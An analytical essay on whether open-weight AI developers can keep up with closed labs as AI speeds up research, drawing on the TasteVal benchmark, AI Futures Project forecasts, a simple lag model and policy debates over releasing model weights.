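Writing code faster helps a lab only if it knows which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models do this on eight open-ended problems from AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for every model so that differences in programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on an H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts also worked on the problems, and the best human attempt at each one served as the standard.

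Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' level with 2.3 times less experimental compute (95% confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37). The figure for the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. At the new rate, a lab whose best model is four months ahead of a rival's gets about 2.5 times as much from each experiment, and a lab with an eight-month lead gets more than six times as much.

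But Sherburn found no such acceleration in the scores models reached by the end of their budget. Those final scores were still doubling only every 14.6 months, and at that rate a four-month lead adds about 20%. Newer models need much less computing to reach a good answer, but their best answers are improving no faster than before. The quality of the best answers may matter more to a lab that wants to discover a method no one else has.

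#### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecast sharply after reading METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that Anthropic's progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, the factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By their rough definition, this milestone is reached when a company would rather keep its AI and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human team with no AI.

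Their record is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their original scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. The group has therefore overestimated the pace of progress once and underestimated it once, and its latest change relies heavily on one uncertain estimate from one company. Lambert disagrees with the most dramatic version of the forecast and expects rapid progress "but not towards general superintelligence", according to the title of an October essay for Interconnects (2026).

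#### What a research speed-up would do to the lag

A simple calculation shows why it matters whether open teams get the same help. Suppose open teams start *L*₀ months behind. The frontier then begins to move *a* times as fast as before, and open teams move *b* times as fast. Once open teams have passed the level the frontier had at the start, their lag after *t* months is

*L* = *t* − (*bt* − *L*₀)/*a*

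The table uses a starting lag of four months, the AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 for *a*, and a frontier that used to gain 2 points a month, so the starting score gap is 8 points.

| Speed-up for open teams (*b*) | Lag after one year | Score gap after one year |
|---|---|---|
| None (1.0) | 7.3 months | 24.8 points |
| Partial (1.4) | 4.5 months | 15.2 points |
| The same as closed labs (1.7) | 2.4 months | 8.0 points |

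If open teams had no help from AI, they would fall about 12 days further behind every month, even if no single method stayed secret. If they had the same help as closed labs, they would stay the same number of points behind, but their lag in time would shrink because the frontier would cover those points faster. In the middle case, the lag hardly changes while the score gap nearly doubles.

Such a lead would come partly from secrecy, which keeps the in-house model away from rivals, and partly from compute, because a lab needs enough chips to run thousands of copies of the model and carry out the experiments they propose. Epoch AI made the same point in April, when it thought the gains were still modest. Companies with more compute can run more AI researchers, so their lead could grow even if the compute gap stayed the same.

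### Why an in-house lead might still leak away

The labs still need revenue from customers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, but still planned to release it widely, reserving the most powerful of those abilities for trusted testers. If a lab held back its best work for a year, open-weight models would also gain on the products it does sell. The published lag, which compares only released models, would then shrink even as the gap hidden by unreleased models grew.

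Companies might avoid this by keeping their strongest models in-house, which Mills reports some people want. Outsiders would then get access through products for business, science and mathematics. A drug company, for instance, might buy a list of promising molecules without being able to query the model itself. Rivals would have very little to distil. But every leading lab would have to do the same, because followers could study any comparable model that one lab released.

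Staff can still tell outsiders about a lab's methods, whatever the lab releases. Lambert says people in Silicon Valley accept that researchers discuss their models' latest technical secrets with friends. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the weights as well. So even forecasters who expect an enormous speed-up don't assume the method behind it would stay secret. A stolen recipe would help a Chinese lab, but it would help open teams only if that lab published something based on it.

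Employees who leave a lab could take less knowledge with them if AI systems take over most of the research. Fewer people would then understand how the newest methods work, and those who left might know only what the models had been asked to do. No lab seems to have reached that point. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026, but the company still employs many people who know what the code is for.

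Open teams can also use AI in their own research. The best model in the TasteVal experiment was Opus 5.5, which anyone can buy, although closed labs' terms may limit what a competitor does with it. Kimi K3.1 Pro is free to download. Open teams will get some of the speed-up, so the 1.0 row in the table is too pessimistic. They probably won't get all of it, because their models are older and they can run fewer copies. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by Mowshowitz, guesses that AI companies use their own models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as members of the public do. Anthropic also has more compute than Moonshot, though the ratio must be far smaller.

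#### Two labs, one discovery

Rivals may also find the same thing independently. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods private.

This is a strong case of parallel discovery, because neither lab could have learned the result by using the other's product. Even if both had kept it secret, neither would have been the only one to have it. But both are among the richest labs in the world, have far more compute than most open-weight developers, and have unreleased models that seem well ahead of the public ones. No open team has announced the same discovery. The case is good evidence that one closed lab can't easily keep an advance from another, but much weaker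 evidence about whether an open team with a tenth of the compute could follow.

It also creates an unusually clean test. Everyone now knows the weaknesses exist, but only a small group knows what they are, and there is no public model to distil. If someone finds them with an open-weight model by the spring, keeping models in-house will look like weak protection. A long period with no public report would be harder to interpret, since a responsible team that found them might tell only a government.

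### Will developers keep releasing weights?

A closed lead could also become permanent if developers of strong models stop publishing them. Companies have moved both towards and away from open releases. Epoch AI notes that Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released R1, while Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases. Meta's chief executive called open-source AI "the path forward" in 2024. The company later turned to closed models, then released Muse Spark Open this autumn.

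Chinese labs have a commercial reason to keep publishing their models' weights. In his interview with Turing Post, Lambert said the labs had told him that this is the only way to win rich American customers, who won't send their data to a service in China. He doubts that the labs have found a better way to make money from open models than Meta did with Llama. Their reason to publish would also weaken if a lab became popular enough to sell its service outside China, or if its investors began to ask why it gives away its most expensive product.

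NVIDIA's motive is easier to understand, because it sells chips and would rather have many AI developers as customers than a few giants that might design their own. In *Open-source AI without Jensen*, Lambert (2026) says that NVIDIA still has this interest after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, but he calls the resignation a major setback for American open models. Amazon's release of Ergo a few weeks later shows that NVIDIA isn't the only large American company willing to pay for open models.

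Governments could instead decide whether closed models stay ahead. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House and Congress considered proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*. In *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (2026) warned on July 12 that new policies could make open models permanently second-class. Technology companies pushed back. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated July 24, compares open weights to the open-source software that runs most of the internet. On September 1, a House subcommittee passed a bill by Rep. Gabe Evans (2026) that would tell the Commerce Department to support American open models.

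Lambert's six-month window ends in January. Meta, Moonshot and Amazon have all released major models since his warning, so the worst outcome hasn't happened so far. In his April bets for Interconnects, he had argued that a ban on open models can't work in practice, because training a model near the frontier costs little compared with deploying AI widely, and some other country would eventually publish one. That is plausible for models slightly behind the frontier but less certain for the strongest ones, since few countries have a lab like Moonshot, and the Chinese government could decide that its country's best models are too valuable or too dangerous to give away.

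If Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba stopped publishing weights tomorrow, open models' lag would start to grow by nearly a day every day until someone else released a better open model. On a chart, the lag would look the same as if open teams had failed to discover a secret. But the four companies would know as much as before, and anyone could check this by testing the closed models they sold instead.
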